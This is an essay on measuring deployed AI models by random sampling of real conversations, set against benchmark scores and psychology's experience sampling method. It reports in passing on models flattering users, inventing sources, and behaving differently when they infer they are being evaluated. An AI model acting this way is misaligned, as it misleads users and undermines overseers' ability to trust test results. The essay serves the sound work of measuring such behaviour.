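# Measuring a deployed AI model by repeated random sampling of its real use

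## Benchmark scores, behaviour rates and the idea of experience sampling

Repeated random sampling measures how an AI model behaves once people are using it. An investigator draws outputs at random from the records of real use, checks each for a defined behaviour, such as flattering the user or inventing a source, and reports the share in which it occurs, called the behaviour rate. A benchmark, the more familiar method, scores a model on a fixed set of test items given under set conditions. Both methods produce a percentage, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

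The models are mostly large language models, programs that answer or continue text and now also search the web, write code and operate other software. People use a deployed model, which is the model plus its system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), its tools and its product settings. Changing the system prompt can change the behaviour, so a behaviour rate applies to the deployed model as a whole.

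This kind of sampling resembles the experience sampling method (ESM) in psychology, which studies people at unpredictable moments of daily life. Psychologists have used ESM since the 1970s, but their claim about why it works may not hold for models.

### What a benchmark score is

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual evaluation procedure. The evaluator gives the model a curated set of prompts. A grader, who may be a person or another model, labels each output 1 if it has the property of interest and 0 if it does not. The evaluator then combines the labels, most often by averaging them. A model that answers 166 of 200 questions correctly scores 83%.

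Averaging over prompts is only one way to summarise benchmark results. Kher and colleagues also estimate the lowest pass rate of any prompt in the set, and the number of prompts on which the model passes with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The choice of summary can matter a great deal. If a model always refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests and always complies with the other one, its average refusal rate is 99% but its lowest pass rate is zero.

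*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two ways to read an average benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance across a wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error, because the set contains only some of the similar questions that might have been written. A difference between two models can therefore be clear on the set but unclear across the wider universe. "Similar" means similar to the benchmark's questions, so neither figure describes performance on what users type.

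How closely a benchmark resembles what users type depends on who wrote it. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared general-purpose English-language benchmarks and found that those with similar aims contain different mixtures of subjects. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) used survey data and usage logs to identify six common uses: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. It found significant gaps in how existing benchmarks covered these uses.

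Safety tests intentionally use prompts that differ from those in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes the usual test prompts as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", since evaluators pick the ones likely to make a model fail. This helps them find failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model fails in real use.

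### Chance and context

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answers should be identical.

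A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports 1,000 answers at temperature zero to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". There were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the server handles many people's requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and a different size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched.

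Answers can differ in wording without differing in behaviour, so a measurement should estimate the chance that an answer has a given property. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability of a prompt, meaning the share of answers to that prompt, over a very large number of tries, in which the behaviour appears. The paper reports many prompts for which this probability was above zero but below 1%. Some were requests for dangerous instructions that the model refused on most tries but occasionally answered. An evaluator who runs such a prompt once will very likely record it as safe.

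Context is the other source of variation. It is everything the model is given when it responds: the conversation so far, instructions, the user's data and the results from its tools. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how much context can matter in real use. Anthropic randomly sampled one million conversations with its model Claude, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of those conversations overall, but in 25% of the ones about relationships and 38% of the ones about spirituality.

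Claude's tendency to flatter can't be reduced to a single number. It is a behavioural distribution, meaning how often the model does each thing it might do across the contexts in which it is used, and an average can hide most of it. NIST gives an example from benchmark data. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question, and the questions differed more from each other. On the logic task, more of the variation came from inconsistency on the same question.

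### The rate in real use

Some notation keeps chance and context apart. Let x stand for a context, P(x) for the share of real use that context x makes up, and p(x) for the chance that the model shows the behaviour in x. The rate in real use, R, is

R = Σₓ P(x) p(x)

where Σₓ means "work out the product for every context and add the results". R is an average of the model's chances, weighted by how often each context comes up. It is the quantity that Williams and colleagues call the prevalence of a behaviour in deployment. A benchmark replaces P with a chosen set of items, Q, where Q(x) is the share of test items that come from context x. Its total, B, is

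B = Σₓ Q(x) p(x)

In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) writes a model's expected performance in the same form, with the mix of prompts as a separate component. Jones and colleagues likewise use separate symbols for evaluation queries and deployment queries.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the behaviour is citing a book or article that does not exist, and the model is used in only three contexts.

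| Context | p(x) | P(x) | P(x)p(x) | Q(x) | Q(x)p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a text the user supplies | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Answering a factual question | 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Compiling a reading list on an obscure subject | 40% | 4% | 1.6% | 60% | 24.0% |
| Total | | 100% | **4.0%** | 100% | **26.2%** |

The model has the same p(x) in every row, yet the benchmark total is more than six times the rate in use. The benchmark is more useful than a random sample for learning how the model handles reading lists, because only one output in 25 in a random sample is a reading list. But it would be a mistake to read 26.2% as the frequency with which users receive invented references. A benchmark can also give a figure below the rate in use. One made up entirely of editing tasks would give 1%.

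An investigator can estimate R by random sampling without knowing P, so nobody has to list the contexts or guess their shares. Suppose the investigator draws a uniform sample, in which every output has the same chance of selection. About 80 in every 100 outputs drawn will be editing tasks, because editing made up 80% of the model's use. In 1,000 draws, the investigator should expect around 40 invented references, with some variation due to chance.

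In Anthropic's data, relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%. They therefore contributed 3 percentage points to the overall rate of 9%, or a third of the sycophancy. The rate in all the other conversations must then have been about 7%. On a test set with half its items on relationships, the same model would have a sycophancy rate of about 16%.

Strictly, a context includes the whole conversation, so hardly any context occurs twice. In practice, researchers group contexts under labels such as "relationships". The formula still holds for groups if p(x) is the average within the group, but that average depends on which contexts the group contains. In Anthropic's data, 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude included sycophancy, compared with 9% of those without pushback. A benchmark could therefore match the real share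 of every topic and still underestimate sycophancy if its items were all single questions with no pushback.

### Does validity come from repetition?

Psychologists face the same problem with people. A questionnaire or laboratory task, like a benchmark, shows how someone responds in a setting the researcher chose. In ESM, a watch or phone signals participants at unpredictable moments over several days of their daily lives, and they immediately note what they are doing and feeling. *Restoration in Its Natural Context*, a paper on using such methods in the psychology of restoration, places ESM in a longer history of efforts to study daily life, including the psychologist Egon Brunswik's random sampling of situations. It lists closeness to real life as one of the approach's main merits and notes that laboratory control sometimes makes a study less like real life.

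A popular summary of ESM says, "Validity in these studies comes from repetition". The idea is that many reports from the same people let a researcher look for patterns that no single report could reveal, such as greater happiness right after meals. Unpredictable timing is also meant to help, because people who do not know when the next signal will come cannot prepare for it and so go on acting naturally.

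Whether the sentence is right depends on the distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree with each other, and validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy will show 72 every time a 70-kilogram person steps on it. The scale is perfectly reliable, but its reading is wrong, and repeating the weighing won't correct it. If the readings also varied slightly at random, averaging many of them would reduce the effect of that variation, but the average would settle near 72 kilograms, not 70.

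Running a benchmark repeatedly is much like this. In the invented example, more runs bring the average closer to 26.2%, not to 4%. Benchmark papers do not always address this difference. In a review of 445 benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only about half of the articles discussed their benchmark's validity, and that nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

At least some ESM researchers distinguish reliability from validity more carefully than the popular summary does. *Putting a Hold on the Downward Spiral of Paranoia* (Collip, Geschwind and colleagues, 2013) used the method in a trial of mindfulness therapy. It credits repeated assessment with "enhanced reliability" and lists ecological validity, meaning that the measurement reflects real life, as a separate advantage. On that account, the validity comes from where people are when the signals reach them, and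 repetition makes the result more reliable.

The claim can still hold if "repetition" means measuring across situations in the proportions in which they really occur. In ESM, each signal may reach the person in a different place. In the notation above, repeated measurements in one context x estimate only p(x), while repeated measurements across contexts drawn from P converge on R. The claim fails if "repetition" only means measuring again, as the bathroom scale example shows.

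A similar argument to the one about timing applies to models. Williams and colleagues point out that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. An investigator who samples ordinary conversations after the fact avoids most of this problem, because those conversations were not tests.

### Whose situations?

ESM studies people in situations that are part of their own lives, whereas users supply a deployed model's contexts. A woman who spends most evenings alone has partly chosen those evenings, and even those she didn't choose are part of the life the researcher wants to describe. In the formula, p(x) depends mostly on the deployed model and P(x) mostly on its users, so a rate measured in traffic describes the two together. When the rate rises, the model, its users or both may have changed.

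The word "mostly" is necessary because users react to what they get. Li gives an example, again with made-up numbers, in which 100 users of each of two models ask for a routine email. Both models succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the stronger model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the weaker one on 30%. The stronger model's usable drafts are mostly excellent, and the weaker model's are mostly generic. Users with an excellent draft return with a difficult request, users with a generic one return with another routine request, and users with an unusable one leave. In the second round, the weaker model therefore gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and succeeds on 83.3% of them. The stronger model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult, and succeeds on 72.2%. Over both rounds, the weaker model has the higher success rate, about 87% compared with 82%. Any benchmark with a fixed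 mix of routine and difficult requests would have scored the stronger model at least as high as the weaker one.

The software around a model also affects the figures. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used methods from personality psychology to look for stable traits in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. They collected 345,667 recorded runs from publicly released benchmarks, not live traffic, and analysed a sample of 27,803 covering 80 models. An agent's behaviour depended on the task and the harness, the software connecting the model to its tools, as well as on the model, so the researchers estimated the effects of task and harness and subtracted them before comparing models. Of 318 candidate features, 79 proved steady within a task, consistent across tasks and different enough between models to count as traits. Subtracting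 these effects is right for studying the model itself, but a study of what people get from the model has to include them.

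## How experience sampling was shown to work in people

Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, Reed Larson and their colleagues at the University of Chicago began sampling people's daily lives in 1975, using the kind of pager hospitals used to call doctors. They avoided asking people afterwards because a large body of research had shown that people recall their own daily behaviour inaccurately. By 1987 the Chicago researchers and others had run enough studies to check whether the method gave trustworthy results.

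Researchers divided the 15 to 18 hours a day when a participant was likely to be awake into blocks of 90 to 120 minutes. They used a table of random numbers to pick one moment in each block to signal the participant, keeping signals at least 15 minutes apart. Most participants got seven to ten signals a day for seven days in a row.

When the pager sounded, the participant filled in a form that took two minutes at most. They wrote down where they were, who they were with, what they were doing and what they were thinking about. They also ticked whether they had to do the activity, wanted to do it or had nothing else to do, and rated their concentration, sense of control and mood. In most studies, researchers discarded any form completed more than 20 minutes after the signal. In a sample of 75 adolescents, 64% responded at once and 87% within ten minutes.

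Chicago coders then sorted the written answers, putting each adult's main activity into one of 154 categories, such as "planning a meal". Two coders agreed 88% of the time, and 96% of the time when the categories were combined into 16 broader groups.

Later studies kept most of this procedure. In *Evidence That a Psychopathology Interactome Has Diagnostic Value, Predicting Clinical Needs*, participants wore a wristwatch that beeped at one random moment in each of ten 90-minute blocks a day, for six days. The researchers discarded reports made more than 15 minutes after the beep and left out anyone with fewer than 20 valid reports of a possible 60.

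### When to signal

*A Practical Guide to Experience-Sampling Procedures* (Christensen, Barrett and colleagues, 2003) describes three ways to decide when people report: at fixed times, such as every evening; when a signal reaches them at an unpredictable moment; or whenever a defined event happens, such as telling a lie.

Fixed reporting times are the easiest for participants, who can plan around them. Christensen and colleagues put the usual response rate at 95% or more when people report on paper once or twice a day, and at about 70% when an electronic device signals them more than eight times a day.

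Fixed questionnaire times are a problem because people can anticipate them. Myin-Germeys and Kuppens (2022), in *The Open Handbook of Experience Sampling Methodology*, give the example of someone who puts off an argument with their spouse because a questionnaire is due in two minutes. A fixed time can also sample the same situation repeatedly. With a daily signal at noon, many people would be at lunch with their colleagues, and lunch would make up a far larger share of the data than of the day.

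Completely random times avoid both problems, but all of a day's signals might fall in the morning. The Chicago design, with one random moment in each block, spreads the signals over the day and still leaves people unsure when the next one will come. Myin-Germeys and Kuppens call this design semi-random and say it is the most common. Every waking moment is about equally likely to be sampled, so situations enter the sample in proportion to the time they take up, much as contexts do in a uniform sample of a model's outputs.

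Random signals work badly for rare events. With one signal in each 90-minute block, the signals would miss a 20-minute panic attack nearly four times in five. Asking people to report every attack avoids this problem, but only if they remember. In *Implementation of Self-Initiated Event-Contingent Ecological Momentary Assessment for Environmental Exposures*, participants used an app to log unpleasant sounds and smells. At follow-up, 14 of the 15 app users with environmental sensitivity, and 14 of the 22 without it, said they had experienced at least one they didn't log. The most common reason was forgetting. Event reports also omit whatever happens between events. The same gap arises when researchers study AI conversations chosen by a detector rather than at random.

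### Did the reports agree with each other?

To test reliability, the Chicago researchers split each person's week in two and compared the halves. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same positions relative to each other, and 0 would mean that the first half did not help predict the second. Across eight ratings, the median correlation was 0.60 for 75 adolescents and 0.74 for 107 adults. For 28 adolescents who took part twice, two years apart, the correlations between their average ratings on the two occasions ranged from 0.45 (for feeling active) to 0.77 (for feeling happy).

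The adults also reported a similar mix of activities in both halves of the week. The adolescents reported more work in the second half, mainly because many had started on a Thursday or Friday, so their weekend fell in the first half. A sample therefore has to cover the whole week to represent it, even if it includes many signals.

Although the averages were steady, people's ratings varied from one report to the next. Differences between persons accounted for between a fifth and a third of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for only about 5%. Most of the variation therefore had other sources, such as changes of mood within the same activity or carelessness in filling in the form.

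Experience sampling bears on an old dispute in psychology about whether personality traits exist. If people act very differently from one situation to the next, it seems pointless to call someone an extravert. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* describes studies in which people rated several times a day, on a scale of 1 to 7, how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable or intellectual they were being. The typical person's ratings varied from one occasion to the next about as much as emotions do, and more than people's average ratings differed from each other.

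A single situation is therefore a poor guide to how a person generally behaves. The most talkative person at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar, and earlier studies that compared behaviour in two situations found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. But when Fleeson averaged each person's ratings over a week and compared one week with another, the correlations were around 0.9. On this view, a trait is a distribution of momentary states, the human counterpart of a model's behavioural distribution. Each person's states vary widely, but around their own average, which hardly changes.

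A standard formula, known as Spearman-Brown, shows how such changeable people can have such steady averages. Let ρ stand for the share of the variation that lies between people, which is also the correlation to expect between two moments picked at random. If each person's average rests on n reports, the correlation between two such averages should be

r = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If single reports correlate at 0.20 (ρ = 0.2), averages of ten reports correlate at 0.71, and averages of 35 reports (five a day for a week) at 0.90. Averaging cancels out most of the momentary ups and downs and leaves the differences between people's typical levels.

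The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that these ups and downs are unrelated from one report to the next. In one Chicago sample, adolescents completed about 31 forms each in a week. With 15 in each half and ρ between 0.20 and 0.33, the formula gives a correlation of 0.79 to 0.88, well above the 0.60 that the researchers found for adolescents. A bad mood or a weekend can affect many reports in a row, so 15 reports may contain much less information than 15 unrelated ones. Psychologists are still working out how many reports they need. In *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, Shryock, Condon and Weston use two sampling studies to test how the number of reports changes the stability of people's averages over a week and over a year.

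Other samples support Fleeson's finding about how much people vary from moment to moment. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* followed more than 900 people for six days and found that differences between people accounted for only 16% to 26% of the variation in momentary personality, depending on the trait. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite earlier work that found a range of 18% to 33%. Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022), in *How Stable, Really?*, signalled only two students, about twice an hour for roughly a week, and both students' ratings of their own personality fluctuated somewhat more than their mood ratings.

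Older people may be an exception. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, differences between people accounted for 31% to 55% of the variation in behaviour and 54% to 67% of the variation in experiences. So the share depends on who takes part and what they rate.

An average also leaves out how widely a person's behaviour ranges. Kloft, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model*, point out that two people can choose the same answer on a questionnaire even though one varies far more than the other. Repeated sampling can measure this variation, but less precisely than it measures the average. Among the older adults, average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 from one week to the next, while how much each person varied correlated at 0.67 to 0.82.

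A person's average also depends partly on where they spend their time. Bauditz and colleagues distinguish the situations people meet from how they interpret them. In their first study, 189 people took part in standardised online group discussions, so everyone met much the same situations. In their second, 1,596 people reported from their daily lives. In both studies, people's momentary personality correlated with how they saw the situation. But in daily life, some of these links became stronger, weaker or reversed depending on the company, the place and the activity. The first study could not have shown this, because it had deliberately removed most of the variety in situations.

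### Were the reports true?

People's reports can be consistent and still wrong, so researchers had to test their validity by comparing them with independent evidence.

One study compared experience sampling with time diaries, in which people write down how they spent their day. The frequencies of activities in the two records correlated at 0.93. The main discrepancy was idling, such as staring out of the window or standing about thinking of nothing in particular. It made up more than 5% of the sampled moments but did not appear in the diaries, presumably because people don't remember it. The close match is encouraging, but both methods rely on self-reports, so an activity that people prefer not to mention may be missing from both.

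Heart rate is harder to misreport. Eight people wore heart and movement monitors along with their pagers, and at each signal they rated how physically active they had been in the past three minutes. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with their heart rate and at 0.36 with the movement readings. The link is real but modest, since the ratings and heart rate share about 17% of their variation. Heart rate also rises for reasons other than exercise. Some people judged their own activity much better than others, with individual correlations from 0.16 to 0.61.

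Researchers also checked whether the reports differed between groups in the expected way. Johnson and Larson found that women with bulimia spent 38% of their waking time eating, thinking about food or doing something else related to food, versus 14% for a comparison group. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since a method could have sizeable errors and still detect a gap that large.

The comparison most relevant to benchmarks was between a single self-esteem test and repeated ratings. Forty-nine mothers of small children took the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a standard questionnaire, once, and also rated their self-esteem at every signal during a week of sampling. Their average ratings correlated with the single test at 0.62 when the ratings used four questions from the same questionnaire, but at only 0.42 when they used a different set of five questions about self-esteem.

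The researchers then divided the answers to those five questions by who was with the women at the time. When the women were alone, their sampled self-esteem correlated with the single test at 0.26, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.36 when only children were present and 0.50 when other adults were there too. The single test seemed to reflect how these women felt about themselves in company much more than how they felt alone.

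Unreliable ratings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the women's average answers to the five questions correlated at 0.86 between the two halves of the week. But with only 49 people, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.02 to 0.50 for the correlation when alone and from about 0.25 to 0.69 with adults present. These intervals overlap, so this study alone isn't enough to establish the pattern.

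Even if the pattern is real, it does not prove the questionnaire wrong. Christensen and colleagues argue that people use different kinds of knowledge to answer "Are you a happy person?" and "How happy are you right now?", and that neither answer is more valid. But it would be a mistake to use the questionnaire score to estimate how the women felt throughout the week, and people can make the same mistake with a benchmark score.

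### Missed signals, reactivity and self-report

In studies of people, repetition made the averages reliable, random timing made the sample cover the whole day, and comparisons with outside measures gave reason to believe the reports. Any one of these can fail without the others, so saying that validity comes from repetition conflates them.

When people miss signals in particular situations, the sample underrepresents those situations. Workers in the Chicago studies answered 80% of their signals on average, and high school students a median of 70%. Most gaps came from technical faults, followed by forgetting the pager or the forms at home, but people also missed signals because they were in church, in a swimming pool or in bed. The adolescents in *In the moment, out of reach?* missed early morning prompts mostly because they were asleep, and late morning prompts mainly because of school. Myin-Germeys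 and Kuppens report an analysis of 1,717 people by Rintala and colleagues, in which people answered 83% of prompts around midday but only 56% between 7.30 and 9 in the morning.

Suppose someone spends 10% of their waking time exercising, and answers half the signals that arrive during exercise and 90% of the others. Out of 100 signals, they will answer 5 while exercising and 81 at other times, so exercise will make up 5.8% of their reports. Sampling them for a year would only give a more precise estimate of the same 5.8%.

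In *Momentary Assessment of Adults' Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior*, participants wore accelerometers, which recorded their movement whether or not they answered a prompt. Those who were underweight or of normal weight were more active around the prompts they missed, averaging 1.35 minutes of moderate to vigorous activity, compared with 0.60 minutes around those they answered. Overweight participants showed no such difference.

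How much this matters in general is less clear. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, used more than 400 facts about people, their behaviour and their surroundings to predict whether 592 participants would answer each questionnaire. The predictions succeeded, so the missing answers were not random. But Myin-Germeys and Kuppens describe a study by Sun and colleagues in which a device recorded short snippets of sound around missed prompts. The recordings gave very little sign that people missed prompts more often in particular moods or kinds of company. Both findings can be right, because missed prompts may distort a study of exercise or sleep but do little harm to one of happiness.

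Late answers cause a similar problem, because a participant who can wait may choose a calmer moment to answer. *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?* stresses that momentary reports should be a representative sample of daily life, and they may not be if people choose which moments to report.

Experience sampling can also miss whole groups of people, and random timing doesn't correct for those who never carry the pager. Only 12% of the unskilled blue-collar workers whom the Chicago researchers approached volunteered, and only half of those completed 30 forms or more. Among clerical workers and technicians, 75% volunteered and finished the study.

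Taking part can also change how people feel or behave. Psychologists call this reactivity, and it resembles the effect of evaluation awareness in models. By the end of the week, 32% of the American adults said that the pager was becoming disruptive or annoying. Both adolescents and adults reported feeling slightly more constrained in the second half of the week, probably because of the study. Unpredictable signals stop participants from preparing for a particular moment, but they still know that someone is studying them. According to Myin-Germeys and Kuppens, reactivity seems to be more of a concern when people rate their drinking or symptoms of depression than when they rate pain, though the evidence is mixed.

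The Chicago researchers also noticed that people's ratings varied less around their own averages in the second half of the week. Participants might have got bored and started ticking the same boxes whatever they were doing. The researchers reasoned that, if so, activities should have explained less of the variation as the week went on. They found no clear drop and concluded that people had become more consistent in how they used the scales. That may be right, but activities explained only about 5% of the variation to begin with, so a drop would have been hard to detect.

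The most basic weakness of ESM is that it depends on what people say about themselves. Csikszentmihalyi and Larson accepted that people might not report honestly on private or illegal activities, or at work if their employer used the method to study productivity. Christensen and colleagues add that people can report only what they are aware of and willing to disclose, and that nobody knows how far answering on the spot reduces the wish to look good. Sampling a deployed model's outputs avoids this problem, because the record contains what the model wrote rather than its own account of it. But somebody still has to decide what counts as flattery or an invented source, and apply that decision to thousands of conversations.

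## Choosing which conversations to record and scoring them

Every behaviour rate is calculated from stored conversations, and for most deployed models one company holds them. An investigator has to decide which conversations are eligible, what counts as one observation, when to draw the sample and who will label it. A mistake in any of these decisions can change the result by far more than the reported margin of error.

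### Who is missing from the logs

The sampling frame is the list of conversations or outputs an investigator can draw from. It nearly always omits some of what the model did. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. They also excluded Temporary Chats, which are for conversations users don't want to keep, and any conversation with a file attached, because their software could not process attachments. They describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic.

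People probably use the model differently outside that slice. Someone who wants a lease checked is likely to attach it, and someone with an embarrassing symptom has a reason to open a Temporary Chat. Business customers often write their own system prompts. A uniform sample of the frame, however large, gives no information about these conversations.

Missed signals cause a similar problem in ESM, but the researcher can count the signals nobody answered. Excluded conversations are more like the factory workers who never agreed to carry a pager, because they can't appear in the sample at all. A person who answers only half the signals during exercise still reports some exercise, whereas API traffic makes up 0% of a sample that excludes it. Within the sampling frame, logs are more complete than pager reports because nobody has to answer a signal.

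Suppose a frame covers 70% of a model's outputs and the behaviour rate inside it is 2%. The frame then contributes 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate could be anywhere from 1.4%, if the behaviour never occurs in the other 30% of outputs, to 31.4%, if it always occurs there. Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the excluded outputs, which the sample doesn't provide.

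Use can also move into or out of the set of conversations being sampled. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a report in which the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because coding had moved to the API. An investigator who sampled only Claude.ai would have seen the mix of uses change, even though some people were doing the same work through different software.

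### Questions from outside the company

Outside researchers usually can't draw from these logs. They can use public collections such as WildChat, which gathered conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. But those conversations are old and lean towards casual and creative use, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out. Anthropic has therefore tried letting outsiders query its private logs through Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio.

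A researcher using Insights writes a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The software tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a description of each. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The researcher receives the tallies and descriptions but does not see the conversations themselves.

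Three groups took part in a pilot in 2026: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. The Stanford and Oxford conversations came from Claude.ai, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, users handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR's preliminary finding is that newer models save people more time. The studies again excluded business and API customers, and the Claude Code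 sample included only consumers who had opted in to having their data used for training.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company could review the outside researchers' results only for privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, confidential information and accuracy. The researchers may publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, helped them adapt their questions to the tool, and had the final say on what to share. It altered or removed clusters covering between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It has published the outputs the researchers received. Outsiders can therefore choose the questions and check the analysis,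 but they can't compare a label with the conversation behind it.

That is a serious limit because the results depend on how a researcher words a question. The partners first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the prompt was badly phrased.

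A question that requires an answer for every conversation is especially risky. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in all of them. According to Anthropic's guidance, descriptions of clusters can't support strong claims about how common a harm is, partly because the tool's instructions favour naming harmful behaviour. Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence.

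The privacy protections seem to have worked. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source program.

### Turns, conversations, users and tasks

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. Suppose one user has 910 turns with a model, 10% of which contain a failure, and nine other users have 10 turns each with no failures. There are at least three correct ways to report the 91 failures in these 1,000 turns.

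| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of turns fail? | 91 ÷ 1,000 | 9.1% |
| What is the failure rate, averaged over users? | (10% + 9 × 0%) ÷ 10 | 1% |
| What share of users meet a failure? | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |

The share of turns is the right figure for estimating how many bad replies the model produces, but it describes a typical user's experience poorly because one person supplied 91% of the data. To get the average over users, an investigator can pick users at random and draw the same number of turns from each. Anthropic did something close to this in its study of personal guidance, where it kept one conversation per user.

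A problem can look much more common when counted by user than by message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. One message is enough to count a person, and most of that person's other messages may be about something else. These rates describe the users rather than the model, but rates of model behavior can differ in the same way.

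Some behaviour only shows up over several turns. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. OpenAI has also described signs of risk that are spread across many messages and easy to overlook in any one of them. A grader that looks at a single reply can miss these. Sampling turns instead of conversations also gives long conversations more weight. A conversation with 200 turns has 200 chances of selection in a uniform sample of turns and one in a uniform sample of conversations.

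For an AI agent, the best unit to record and score is usually the whole task, from the user's instruction until the agent finishes or stops. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file or running a program, so a low rate of harm per call can mean a much higher rate per task. If an agent does something harmful in one call out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, a task of 200 calls has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including at least one. Failures within one task are seldom independent, so the real figure may differ. A user who asked for a database to be tidied would consider the task a failure if the agent deleted the wrong table, even if the other 199 calls went well.

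The investigator should also draw tasks rather than calls, because drawing calls would select long tasks far more often than short ones. The investigator should still record the number of calls in each task, since the rate per task might rise only because people have started giving the agent longer jobs.

It can be hard to tell where a task begins and ends. PPC Land notes that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the report it covers labelled as separate tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that when one agent session starts others, a message written by a model can look exactly like one typed by a person. METR checked 100 supposedly human messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, so the problem was probably small in its data. But an investigator who counts "user turns"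 without such a check may be counting a model's instructions to itself. It makes more sense to count agent-started sessions as part of the task that led to them.

### What random timing adds

Unpredictable signals stop ESM participants from preparing. Stored conversations don't need this safeguard because they are already over when the investigator draws them. Spreading the sample over time is still worthwhile because companies replace the model and edit its system prompt, users find new uses for it, and school holidays may change the traffic.

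Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates varied within each OpenAI deployment with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile the reverse was true, so the largest changes came with new models. For many behaviours, the choice of week could therefore affect the measured rate more than the choice of model.

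The researchers point out that OpenAI updated system prompts during the deployments, so the variation does not come from users alone. Chance must also account for some of it. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over roughly seven weeks, or 27,000 a week. If each conversation supplied one turn, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear fewer than three times in an average week, and its measured rate could easily double or halve without any real change. Several of the behaviours in the study were at least that rare.

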